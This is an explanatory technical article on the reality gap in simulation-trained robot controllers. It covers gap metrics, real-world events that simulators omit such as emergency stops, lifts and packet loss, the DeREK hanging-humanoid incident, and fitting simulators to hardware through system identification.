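# Sim-to-real gaps in robot reinforcement learning: the real-world events that simulators leave out

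## What simulation training is and what the reality gap means

In simulation training, or sim-to-real learning, engineers train a robot's controller inside a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, then run it on the physical machine. The controller, called a policy, is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. Engineers use the method for legged robots, drones, arms and hands. The computer model is never exact, because it gets some physics wrong, such as the friction of a floor, and leaves some events out. For example, a typical simulator doesn't include people pressing an emergency stop, taking over the controls or picking the robot up. Researchers call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap.

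### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. Time is divided into short steps, often several dozen a second. The state of the world at each step includes every fact that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds, the position of a cup and the slipperiness of the ground. The robot receives only an observation, which consists of its sensor readings, and the policy uses it to compute an action, such as a target angle for each joint. The simulator then calculates the next state and a reward, a number that the engineers have defined in advance. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company rewarded its simulated humanoids for imitating human walking, with further reward terms for power consumption, resistance to shoves and matching a target velocity.

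A run of steps from a starting state to an end is an episode. It may end because the robot finishes the task, falls over or runs out of time, and a reset then puts the simulated robot back into a starting state. The discounted return adds up the rewards of an episode and gives later ones less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far into the future rewards still have much effect on the policy. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward one second away is weighted at about 61%, and a reward ten seconds away at less than 1%. The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onwards.

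Training starts with a policy network whose actions are close to random. In a common family of algorithms, the policy acts for a while and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of the states it reaches. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual choice from this family for robots. The algorithm makes actions that led to more return than the critic's estimate slightly more likely in similar circumstances, and actions that led to less return slightly less likely. It then discards the old experience, collects a new batch with the updated policy and repeats the cycle, perhaps thousands of times.

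This need for fresh experience is the main reason for working in simulation. *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Liu, describes data from real robots as slow, expensive and potentially unsafe to collect, with a risk of damage to the hardware. A simulated fall damages no hardware, and a simulator can run many copies of the robot at once. Even if each copy ran no faster than real time, 4,096 of them would gather about 170 days of experience in an hour. The company Figure ran thousands of simulated humanoids in parallel, each with slightly different physical properties, and collected years of experience in a few hours.

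Simulators also provide privileged information, such as exact contact forces, which the critic can use during training but the robot cannot measure. Unlike a physical robot, a simulator can be reset to exactly the same state, so an engineer can replay the same slip a thousand times with a different action each time. However, *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that resetting at the moment an object slips ends the episode before the recovery that the deployed policy will need.

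### The two gaps

The standard formal model of this set-up is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state. "Partially observable" means that the sensors reveal only some of that state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by seven items: the set of possible states 𝒮; the set of actions 𝒜; the set of observations 𝒵; the transition model 𝒯, which gives the next state for a state and an action; the observation model 𝒪, which gives the sensor readings for a state; the reward function ℛ; and the discount factor γ. ℳ is the whole model, and ℳᵣ is the version that describes reality. Because the robot has no direct access to the state, its policy π acts on a belief, an estimate of the state built up from past observations and actions. In practice,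 a network often uses a short history of sensor readings instead.

Simulation and reality are then two POMDPs that ought to match. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the reality gap mainly by comparing their transition models and their observation models:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

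$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and 𝔼 is an average over the states and actions that occur in reality. The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to one particular policy. If J(π) is the expected discounted return of the policy π, then

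$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A large dynamics gap need not produce a performance gap, as an invented example shows. Let D be the total variation distance, which is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. A wheeled robot earns a reward of 1, without discounting, for reaching a line on the floor 90 cm away. Each step moves it 10 cm in the simulator but only 9 cm in reality, because the real wheels are worn. The outcomes differ at every step, so the dynamics gap is 1, its maximum. The policy drives the robot until its sensor detects the line. This takes nine steps in simulation and ten in reality but earns 1 in both, so the performance gap is zero.

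Suppose the wheels are now repaired, so that simulated and real steps agree perfectly, and the line is moved to 10 metres, a hundred steps away. In the real building, there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody halts the robot, ending the run. The dynamics gap is only 0.01. The simulated robot always arrives, but the real one arrives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the performance gap is 0.63.

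Averaging hides the halt because an event that occurs once in ten thousand steps adds at most 0.0001 to the dynamics gap by this measure, however badly the policy handles it. The result also depends on the choice of D. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, the halt contributes about 0.01 if the simulator's model is written first, as in the formula above. If the real model is written first, the divergence is infinite, because the simulator assigns zero probability to an event that happens.

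Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly and does not need to, because a robust policy can tolerate the differences. For them, the aim of sim-to-real transfer is a small performance gap. But a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and on the robot has a gap of zero, so anyone judging whether a robot is ready also needs the policy's real-world return.

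Real hardware behaves much like the invented robot. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a simulation-trained policy that picks up objects. With the table raised by 6 mm, the robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A compliant gripper, which gives way a little on contact, raised the lifts to 63.3% and cut the safety stops to 16.7%. The robot did better with the compliant gripper even though the policy had trained only on rigid bodies, so the change made the robot less like its simulator.

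### Four places where simulation and reality part

Surveys divide the reality gap in different ways. Aljalbout and colleagues sort its causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, while *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) organises the methods for closing it by the parts of the decision process (state, action, transition and reward). *Physical AI* has the most useful division for studying events that simulators leave out, because it separates errors in the simulator's laws from situations the training doesn't cover.

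| Gap | What differs | Typical symptom | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the world responds to an action | Overshoot, unexpected slipping or jamming | Replay the same commands in simulation and on the robot, and compare the responses |
| Observation | What the sensors report | A correct movement at the wrong place or time | Compare sensor readings for matched states, and measure the delay |
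| Distribution | Which starting states, objects and tasks occur | Failures that cluster on unfamiliar objects or layouts | Break the results down by condition |
| Objective | What counts as success | Simulated successes that fail in reality | Check the success rule against physical outcomes |

Each gap needs its own remedy. System identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements of the robot, narrows the dynamics gap. Domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many simulations with different parameters, makes it tolerant of what the measurements miss. Engineers can also change the robot to match the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) gives each joint a controller that makes the real motor respond like the idealised one in the simulator. None of these methods addresses an objective gap. If the simulator counts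 a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, training doesn't reward the policy for seating it firmly enough to stay in a real socket.

An emergency stop spans more than one row of the table. Part of it is mechanical: the power drops, the brakes close and an arm sags. A simulator without brakes is missing a mechanism, which *Physical AI* counts as part of the dynamics gap. My invented robot's halt appeared in the transition model for the same reason.

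The rest of the gap depends on what happens during training. A physics engine computes what given forces do in a given state, but it does not simulate a person deciding to press a button. Even if the engine modeled friction, masses and motors perfectly and correctly predicted how a robot's legs swing when someone lifts it, no training episode would include a lift unless an engineer wrote one in. Omitted events are therefore mostly a distribution gap, if that term covers what happens during an episode as well as how it starts.

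### Stops, takeovers and handbacks

A person triggers an emergency stop to halt the machine, whatever its controller is doing. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a force exceeds its limit. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot cells, lists the two separately, alongside the normal stop, and has another heading for restart and reset.

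In a takeover, the robot keeps moving, but a person or a safety system controls it instead of the policy. An operator may steer a robot out of a corner with a joystick, or a collision checker may replace a dangerous movement with a safe one. Handback is when control returns to the policy after a stop or a takeover. It resembles a reset to a starting state that nobody designed. The arm may be somewhere new, the object may be gone, and the recent sensor history may include movements that the policy did not command.

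The Shanghai team recommends that robot logs used for training separately record a policy's own decision to abort, an intervention by the safety system, a human emergency stop and an equipment failure, because each has a different meaning for learning. A single "failed episode" label would treat an episode stopped because the robot moved dangerously the same as one stopped because a technician went to lunch.

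### From evolved robots to graphics processors

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Three years later, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the problem on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They used artificial evolution, which breeds and mutates controllers over many generations, to produce small neural networks in simulators with no noise, the noise measured on the robot, or double that amount. They then scored, out of ten, how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one. Obstacle avoidance averaged 6.2 without noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise, and light seeking averaged 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores were subjective, and each average covers only five networks. One network from the noiseless simulator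 circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, but the real robot could not repeat a turn exactly and ended up hitting objects on its blind side. Graphics processors later made simulation much faster. Isaac Gym, a 2021 simulator, ran physics and learning on the same graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times faster than pipelines that simulated on ordinary processors, and by 2022 researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes its successor, which added photorealistic camera images. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that installs with a single command and runs thousands of environments on one graphics processor.

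### Two transfers from 2026

Policies now move to hardware without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. *FetchMan* (August 2026) reported a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, that walks to an object and grasps it using cameras on the head and wrist. It succeeded in 73.3% of trials on the physical robot, with no real-world data at any stage of its training. The result depended heavily on DINOv3, a vision network pretrained on photographs. Replacing it with another pretrained network, SigLIP, lowered success in simulation from 67% to 42%. The drop was larger on the robot, where the SigLIP version succeeded in 8.3% of grasping trials and none of the trials that combined walking and grasping.

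The table tennis robot Ace is the more demanding case, because a human opponent is trying to beat it. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, trained its rally policies entirely in simulation, on single shots. In matches in April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals. The simulator had no model of how a human plays, so the team could not train for winning. Instead, they rewarded the policies for returning the ball with a chosen landing speed and spin, which leaves an objective gap between what was rewarded and winning. Ace still coped with balls that bounced off the net, which Dürr and colleagues call rare and hard to simulate.

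Ace's training used real data through the simulator. The team fitted the simulator's physics to recorded play and drew the starting positions and speeds of the simulated balls from data. *Physical AI* cautions that "zero-shot" usually rules out only further training on the target robot, not the use of real measurements elsewhere in the process. Even so, the simulator overestimated air drag on very fast shots, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). The engineers discovered this only when stronger opponents drew the robot into harder smashes, some of which landed on the simulated table but flew past the real one.

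## Listing the real events that the simulator omits

Omitted events are harder to find than physics errors, such as the inaccurate air drag in Ace's simulator. An engineer who compares simulated and recorded joint angles will notice that the friction is wrong, but won't learn that a cleaner lifts the robot over a cable every evening. Engineers have to list such events using records and information from the people who work with the robot, then check what the simulator does when each one would occur.

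### Where to look

Operator logs are the obvious place to start. The most useful entries are often unrelated to the task, such as a pause while a delivery came through. For failures during the task, an engineer can repeat the logged action in simulation and see whether it fails there too. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina et al., 2025) automates this check for robots that move and arrange objects. When an action doesn't have the predicted result, the system rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. It records a sim-to-real gap if the simulated outcome differs from the real one. If the two match, the error was in the robot's learned model of its own actions.

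The method assumes that the robot doesn't break and that nobody else disturbs the scene. If a tray fell because a colleague bumped the table, the system would record a sim-to-real gap, just as it would if the simulated friction were wrong. Somebody still has to read the log to distinguish the two causes.

Published robot data is a poorer guide, because cleaning removes some of the evidence. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10,200 hours of robot trajectories and marked 135 hours for exclusion. Their checks flagged sudden jumps in motion, extreme values and disagreement between the commanded action and the robot's state, among other things. These filters are sensible for training data, but a protective stop or a person grabbing the arm can leave the same traces. A team that filters its own logs this way should review the excluded frames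 before deleting them.

When a robot's controller aborts a movement, it reports a fault code that identifies the cause. The manual's list of these codes is close to a ready-made list of the events a simulator omits, often with the exact trigger for each. For instance, the research arm from Franka Robotics must receive a command every millisecond, and it discards any that arrive late. According to the company's *Minimum system and network requirements*, the arm replaces a missing motion target by extrapolating its previous movement at constant acceleration, and replaces missing motor torques by repeating the last ones. After 20 missed commands in a row, it stops and reports a "communication_constraints_violation".

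A policy that acts fifty times a second takes one step every 20 milliseconds, so the arm can go from normal operation to a stop between two of the policy's decisions. At one metre per second, it travels about 2 cm in that time without instructions. The error can come from the control computer as well as the network. Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* guide for the same arm lists a processor that can't compute the commands in time, and one user on GitHub got the error frequently with one version of the Linux kernel and very rarely with another.

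Documentation doesn't settle every question. In a discussion on GitHub (2024) about a software library for Universal Robots arms, a user reported that the arm moved a long way after the connection dropped, because the library kept extrapolating. A maintainer replied that the extrapolation should end once the arm had missed the permitted number of packets. Engineers can check what their own arm does by unplugging the cable while it moves slowly and recording the motion.

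The safety controller is the hardware and software that can slow or stop the robot regardless of the policy. Its manual gives the speed and force limits, the forbidden zones, the types of stop and the steps for restarting. To reproduce a stop in simulation, an engineer needs to know whether the motors still have power afterwards, whether the brakes have closed, and whether the controller still holds the last target. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall, so its emergency stop has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe pose.

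Engineers should also watch somebody switch the robot on at the start of the day and off at the end. In the GitHub guide for trackerLabDeploy, which runs policies on Unitree humanoids, the robot starts with limp joints. The operator presses a button to move the joints to a default pose, lowers the hoist until the feet touch the ground and only then starts the policy. A simulator usually replaces this routine with a reset that places the robot upright on the floor. At REK, a robot-fighting company in San Francisco, four humanoids hang from frames between sessions, according to Futurism.

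The list should also cover the end of a run. Wells (2026) reported in *Robot Crashes Into Electrical Box in Viral Video* that a Unitree running robot crossed a finish line in August 2026, ran into an electrical box and collapsed. Wells gives no cause, but if a simulated race ends at the line, the policy never practises braking.

### What the list contains

The entries below apply to most walking robots and robot arms. The middle column describes a simulator with ordinary settings. Engineers can add many of the missing effects by hand.

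| Event | What a typical simulator does instead | How the omission shows on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage drops | Provides full motor torque at all times | Fast or strenuous movements fall short, especially late in a shift |
| Motors heat up | Keeps motor behaviour constant | Movements change during a long run, or a motor cuts out |
| Parts wear | Keeps gears and joints as new | Vibration, looseness and results that drift over weeks |
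| A joint fails | Moves every joint as commanded | The robot falls or misses, because the policy still relies on the dead joint |
| Commands or readings arrive late | Delivers them at once | Overshoot and jerky motion |
| Single packets go missing | Delivers every packet | Short stretches of extrapolated or repeated motion |
| A long signal loss triggers a safe stop | Leaves the policy in control | Freezing, slowing or fallback movements that the policy has never met |
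| Emergency stop | Continues the episode | The robot halts in mid-movement, and an arm may sag |
| Protective stop | Lets high contact forces pass | Repeated halts during contact tasks |
| Virtual wall | Lets the robot move anywhere | The robot stalls at a boundary that its sensors don't show |
| Current limit | Gives the motor whatever current it needs | Weaker motion than the policy commanded |
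| A person pushes the robot | Leaves it undisturbed | Stumbling or an exaggerated recovery |
| A person lifts it | Keeps the feet near the floor except in jumps and falls | Legs kick or step in the air |
| A person holds it | Lets every limb move freely | The robot strains against the person's grip |
| It hangs from a frame | Starts it standing on the floor | Violent balance corrections |
| An operator takes over | Takes every action from the policy | A sudden jump at handback |
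| Reset after an episode | Returns the robot and objects instantly to set positions | The next attempt begins in an unfamiliar state |
| Scoring an episode | Computes rewards from exact contacts and positions | Nobody can compute the same score from the robot's sensors |

Some of these omissions become visible only when the robot nears the limits of its hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a motor's maximum torque falls in proportion to the battery voltage, and that simulators rarely include batteries because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age. If the voltage drops by 15%, a walk that needs 40% of the motors' full torque looks the same as before, but a jump that needs 90% fails. A team that tests only walking, or only with fresh batteries, would miss the problem.

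How much a robot's motors heat up depends partly on the policy. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compared a learned policy with Unitree's own controller for getting its G1 humanoid off the ground. Unitree's controller takes 11 seconds and heats the arm motors significantly. The learned policy takes less than 6 seconds and puts more of the load on the legs, whose motors have more than three times the torque limit of the arm motors. If a simulator doesn't model heat, training does not discourage heavy use of the arms unless engineers add a term for this to the reward.

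Aljalbout and colleagues write that real robots often have a mechanism that brings them gradually to a safe stop after a long loss of communication packets, and that simulators almost never include it. They also warn that a policy may fail to react to safety mechanisms that were absent from its training, such as virtual walls, which are software limits on where the robot may go. They don't measure how often this happens. Suppose, for example, that an arm's policy has learned in simulation that when the hand stops short of its target, friction is the cause and a stronger command will free it. When a virtual wall stops the hand, the policy also sends stronger commands, which the safety software blocks. If an operator then switches the wall off, the arm may lurch forward.

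Simulated people usually follow fixed paths or react in simple ways, and Aljalbout and colleagues expect policies to exploit this. A delivery robot whose simulated pedestrians always step aside could learn to drive straight at people.

The last two rows of the table concern the training code rather than the physics, so they are easy to overlook. The robot developer Menlo gives its critic the humanoid's true velocity, the height of each foot and whether each foot touches the ground. This does no harm on the robot because the critic is used only in the simulator. Problems arise when engineers use such data to compute rewards or end episodes. For example, ending every episode as soon as a knee touches the ground cuts off the recovery, just as a reset at the moment of a slip does.

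### A humanoid hanging from a frame

On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv of REK posted a video of the company's humanoid, DeREK, hanging from a crane and thrashing its arms and legs until the crane fell over. Liv's explanation, as Futurism quoted it, was that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Such a policy controls the arms and legs together and keeps the robot balanced. It can behave like this without any fault in the hardware or the code:

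1. The policy works from the robot's rotation speed, the direction of gravity relative to its body, the angles and speeds of its joints, its own previous action and the operator's command. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, used these inputs for a Unitree G1. None of them directly reports whether the feet touch the ground.
2. In training, the robot stands or walks on a floor. When its body tilts unexpectedly, it is usually starting to fall. Moving the legs corrects the tilt, because the floor pushes back on the feet.
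3. On a rope, the body tilts and turns as it swings, so the policy receives readings much like those at the start of a fall.
4. The policy moves the legs to correct the tilt, but there is no floor to push against. The moving legs twist the body the other way and make the rope swing harder.
5. The next readings show more tilt, and the policy makes a larger correction. This loop repeats dozens of times a second. The readings soon lie far outside anything in the training data, where the network's output may have little to do with balance.

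This can happen quickly. As an invented example, suppose that each correction on the floor reduces the tilt by 30%, leaving less than a fifth of it after five corrections, but that the same correction on the rope increases the tilt by 10%. At fifty corrections a second, a tilt of 2 degrees on the rope would pass 20 degrees in half a second.

Dong and colleagues observed this behaviour on a physical G1. Their baseline policy responded to the normal swinging of the rope as if the robot were losing its balance, and its emergency corrections caused violent oscillations. The team's remedy was to add the rope to the training simulator as a virtual spring and damper attached to the pelvis:

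$$F = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x})$$

Here x is the position of the pelvis, x_des is the point the rope pulls it towards, and the dots denote speeds. The stiffness K_p sets how hard the spring pulls, and the damping K_d keeps the robot from bouncing. Raising x_des lifts the simulated robot off the floor. The team gradually increased the forces during training and varied when and where it applied them.

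In simulated tests on a rope, the force training reduced the average error in the arm joints from 1.16 to 0.20 radians and a measure of abrupt changes in the policy's actions from 4.52 to 0.38. On the real robot, only the policy with the full training completed a sequence of being lifted, working in the air and landing. The robot had no contact sensor in its feet, so its other readings must contain enough information to distinguish hanging from falling. One possible clue is how easily the legs move when they carry no weight.

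These results make Liv's explanation plausible but don't prove it. Futurism wrote that the video might be a publicity stunt, and eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) gave a different account, in which DeREK had "lost his stability sensors".

Reports also disagree about which model the robot was. In *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (2025), Ngo called it a Unitree H1, as did an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). Fox News called it an H1 in its article but a G1 in the caption of a photo from REK. It was most likely a G1. REK used two G1s in a fight that September, according to Robohorizon's *REK's Inaugural Robot Cage Fight* (2025). In Stone's *Giant fighting robots step into the ring at new San Francisco storefront* (2026), Liv recalled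 that REK's earlier robots were four and a half feet tall (about 137 cm), which is closer to the G1's height of about 132 cm than to the H1's of about 180 cm.

News stories often mention DeREK together with an incident from May 2025, when a video showed an H1 flailing on a test frame near two workers in a Chinese factory. Nobody has established why the H1 flailed. heise online's *Malfunction* described a coding error as likely. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated a YouTube channel's theory, which Unitree had not confirmed, that the tether had disturbed the robot's balance.

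Accounts of how the May incident ended also differ. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the robot stopped moving once a worker pulled the crane back and the robot was hanging in the air. If it stopped by itself, that counts against the explanation Liv gave for DeREK, since hanging free should have made the thrashing worse. But heise online reported that an engineer switched the robot off, in which case the stop is not evidence about the cause.

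### Simulate, randomise, hand over or forbid

For each event on the list, engineers can simulate it, randomise it, give it to a separate controller or forbid the situation in operation.

Simulating an event makes sense when engineers know how it works and the policy can respond usefully. Lost packets on the Franka arm are a good candidate. The manufacturer has published the rule, so a few lines of code can drop commands, extrapolate the motion and stop the arm after 20 misses. The policy can then learn to continue smoothly after a short gap. Virtual walls may be even easier to simulate, because engineers can often run the robot's own safety software inside the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this kind of matching, and list missing filters and safety checks among the small differences that degrade performance. The policy may learn to rely on a simulated wall, so engineers have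 to test for that separately.

Randomising takes less work than detailed modelling when engineers know what an event does but not how strongly it will act at a given moment. To train for a weak battery, the simulator can draw a new torque limit for each episode, say between 80% and 100% of the full value, without modelling battery chemistry. The policy may then become more cautious even when the battery is full. Engineers still have to write an event such as a takeover into the simulator before they can randomise it.

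A separate controller suits events that call for the same response whatever the robot is doing, particularly if the response has to work when the policy is wrong. The emergency stop of a humanoid is the clearest case. The fallback controller of Sun and colleagues brings the robot to a stable stand with both feet on the ground and its arms raised alongside its body. It can't do this from every position, so they define the stoppability of a state x as the probability that a stop beginning there succeeds:

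$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches the final pose within } T_{\max} \text{ and stays safe until then} \mid x\big)$$

A stop is "safe" if the robot doesn't fall, hit anything forbidden or exceed its joint limits. To estimate the probability of a safe stop, the team takes states from logs of the real robot, runs the fallback controller from each one in simulation and trains a neural network on the outcomes. The network estimates this probability continuously while the robot works. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the system starts the stop before the robot reaches a position from which it would probably fall.

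In an older example, Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a recovery policy took over from a legged robot's learning policy whenever the robot came close to losing its balance. Engineers who use a separate recovery controller still have to check in which situations it works. A humanoid on a rope can't reach a pose with both feet on the ground, so it needs a different emergency stop. Cutting the power may be suitable, because the frame holds the robot up.

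Forbidding a situation requires no training and works for any policy. It suits events that happen only when staff cause them, such as starting a policy on a hanging robot. In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid policy to withstand strong forces on its hands, but the GitHub instructions still require users to make sure the feet touch the ground before the policy starts. Operators can rehearse this order in simulation with Unitree's *unitree_rl_lab* on GitHub, where an elastic band replaces the hoist. They lower the robot until its feet touch the ground, start the policy and then release the band.

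A written rule depends on people remembering it, and if Liv's account is right, REK's team did not. Software can enforce the rule by preventing the policy from starting until the leg motors carry the robot's weight. Even in the correct order, the rope still pulls on the robot for a short time after the policy starts, and Dong and colleagues warn that this pull readily makes robots unstable. Some work requires the robot to hang from a rope, such as the window cleaning that their robot also did, so engineers have to simulate suspension.

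Rules also work only if people know them. A factory manager can forbid staff to lift a robot while its policy is running, but a visitor to a shop or museum may pick it up anyway. For robots in shops and museums, engineers need to train the policy to handle being lifted or add a controller that detects the lift and relaxes the legs.

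## Fitting the simulator to the robot

Before engineers add a stop or a lift to a simulator, they need it to reproduce ordinary motion. Otherwise, when a policy fails a simulated lift, they can't tell whether it can't handle lifts or the simulated joints respond wrongly to every command. The usual method is system identification, which means finding parameter values that make the simulated robot move like the real one. If no values work, engineers can train a model that corrects the simulator, or change the robot so that it is easier to simulate.

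### Record, replay and adjust

1. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and log the commands and the resulting motion, using one clock for both.
2. They put the simulated robot in the same starting pose and send it the same commands at the same times. The policy plays no part in this replay.
3. They compute the replay error, which measures how far the simulated motion is from the recorded motion.
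4. They adjust parameters such as mass, friction, motor gain (the torque a motor delivers divided by the torque requested) and delay, then replay the commands again. They repeat this until the error stops falling.
5. They replay held-out recordings, which they did not use for the fit. A much larger error on these means that the parameters matched the original recordings for the wrong reasons.

A common form of the replay error is the average squared difference in joint angles:

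$$E(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\big\rVert^2$$

Here q_i is the set of joint angles at sample i, k is the number of samples, and p is the set of parameters.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, used this formula for several four-legged robots. They held each robot's body in the air so that unmeasured ground forces could not distort the fit, and swung all the joints back and forth at gradually increasing speed. For a robot with 12 joints, they fitted 49 parameters: an inertia, two kinds of friction and an angle offset for each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. The simulator replayed the commands on 4,096 copies of the robot, each with different parameter values. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, then generated new values near the most successful ones. The search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics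 card.

About 20 seconds of recorded motion per robot was enough to fit the simulator. The team then trained walking policies without randomising the robot's own physics, although they varied the ground and pushed the robot. On ANYmal, a dog-sized quadruped, a policy trained in the unfitted simulator failed to walk forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. With a policy trained in the fitted simulator, ANYmal walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second when the commanded speed was 1 metre per second.

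Replaying a whole walk is harder than replaying legs in the air. If the simulated robot falls half a second into the recording, the rest of the comparison is useless. One solution is to restart the simulator from every recorded state and compare only the next step, which Liu describes as the simplest form of system identification. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) instead compares the overall distribution of the robot's internal sensor readings, without matching them moment by moment. One version uses CMA-ES to fit friction and armature, the inertia that a motor's spinning parts add to a joint.

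### A delay mistaken for friction

A low replay error does not prove that the parameters are right. Consider an invented joint whose motor controller computes torque as

$$\tau = P\,(\text{target} - \text{angle}) - D \times \text{speed}$$

The stiffness P is 50 newton-metres per radian and the damping D is 1 newton-metre-second per radian. The joint also has friction d that grows with speed, with a true value of 0.5 in the same units as D. Commands reach the motor after a delay T of 10 milliseconds. When the target moves at a steady speed, the joint follows it with a time lag of

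$$\text{lag} = T + \frac{D + d}{P} = 0.010 + \frac{1.5}{50} = 0.040 \text{ seconds}$$

Suppose the engineers' simulator has no delay. With the correct friction, its joint lags by 30 milliseconds instead of 40. At 2 radians per second, the simulated joint is therefore 0.02 radians ahead of the real one, and the replay error is 0.0004. The search can eliminate this error by raising the friction from its true value of 0.5 to 1.0, which increases the lag to 40 milliseconds. The replay then matches the real motion even though the friction is wrong.

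Another recording at a different steady speed would not reveal the mistake, because the lag doesn't depend on speed. The held-out test has to change something that affects friction and delay differently, such as the stiffness or the suddenness of the command:

| Test | Real joint | Simulator with doubled friction and no delay | Simulator with correct friction and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady motion, stiffness 50 | Lags by 40 ms | Lags by 40 ms | Lags by 40 ms |
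| Steady motion, stiffness 100 | Lags by 25 ms | Lags by 20 ms | Lags by 25 ms |
| Sudden command | Starts moving after 10 ms | Starts moving at once | Starts moving after 10 ms |

The mistake matters because friction absorbs energy and a delay does not. A policy trained with doubled friction learns to push hard and let friction stop the leg. On the robot, the leg overshoots, and the policy's correction arrives 10 milliseconds late. If the policy responds to the overshoot with another strong push, the leg may start to shake.

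Bjelonic and colleagues included a delay in their fit and found it to be 7.5 milliseconds on two of their robots. On one of these robots, Tytan, they fitted the parameters at a stiffness of 60 and then tested them at 145, where the simulated legs still followed the real ones closely.

Engineers cannot detect some errors from recordings of freely moving joints. A motor that delivers 10% too little torque moves a joint exactly as a perfect motor would if the inertia and friction were 11% higher. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore treated the controller's stiffness and damping as known rather than fitting them. Attaching a weight can distinguish low torque from high inertia and friction, because the engineers know how much inertia they have added. When the team tested a single motor this way, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15% with a weight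 attached.

On the complete robot, however, the fitted inertia of one joint was about four times what the motor test predicted. The team attributes this partly to errors in the computer model of the leg, which the fit offset by raising the joint's inertia. A fitted parameter that makes the simulated robot move correctly may therefore be a poor measurement of the physical property it is named after.

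### When the equations are wrong

Sometimes no parameter values reproduce a recording from the robot, because the simulator's equations lack the mechanism that produced it. Engineers can then train a model on the remaining error. The model can correct the torque at a joint, the action sent to the simulator, the motion the simulator outputs, or the simulated sensor readings.

ANYmal's older motors were a good case for correcting the simulator's torque, because each one drives its joint through gears and a spring, under several nested controllers with internal states that nobody can measure directly. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the equations for these motors with an actuator network, a small neural network that predicts the torque at a joint. Its inputs are the joint's speed and its distance from the target position,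 now and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The earlier values help the network infer the motor's internal states.

To collect training data, the team moved the robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles a second while people disturbed the robot by hand. ANYmal has torque sensors in its joints, so the network could learn from measured torques. Its 12 identical motors produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. On recordings not used for training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

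On the real robot, policies trained with the ideal motor, or with a conventional motor model that the team had spent over a week tuning, could not take a single step without falling. Trained with the actuator network, ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation and 25% above its previous record. It also got up from all nine fallen poses the team tried. The team also varied body masses randomly during training, so the network wasn't the only reason for the transfer, but the failed policies had the same training apart from the motor model.

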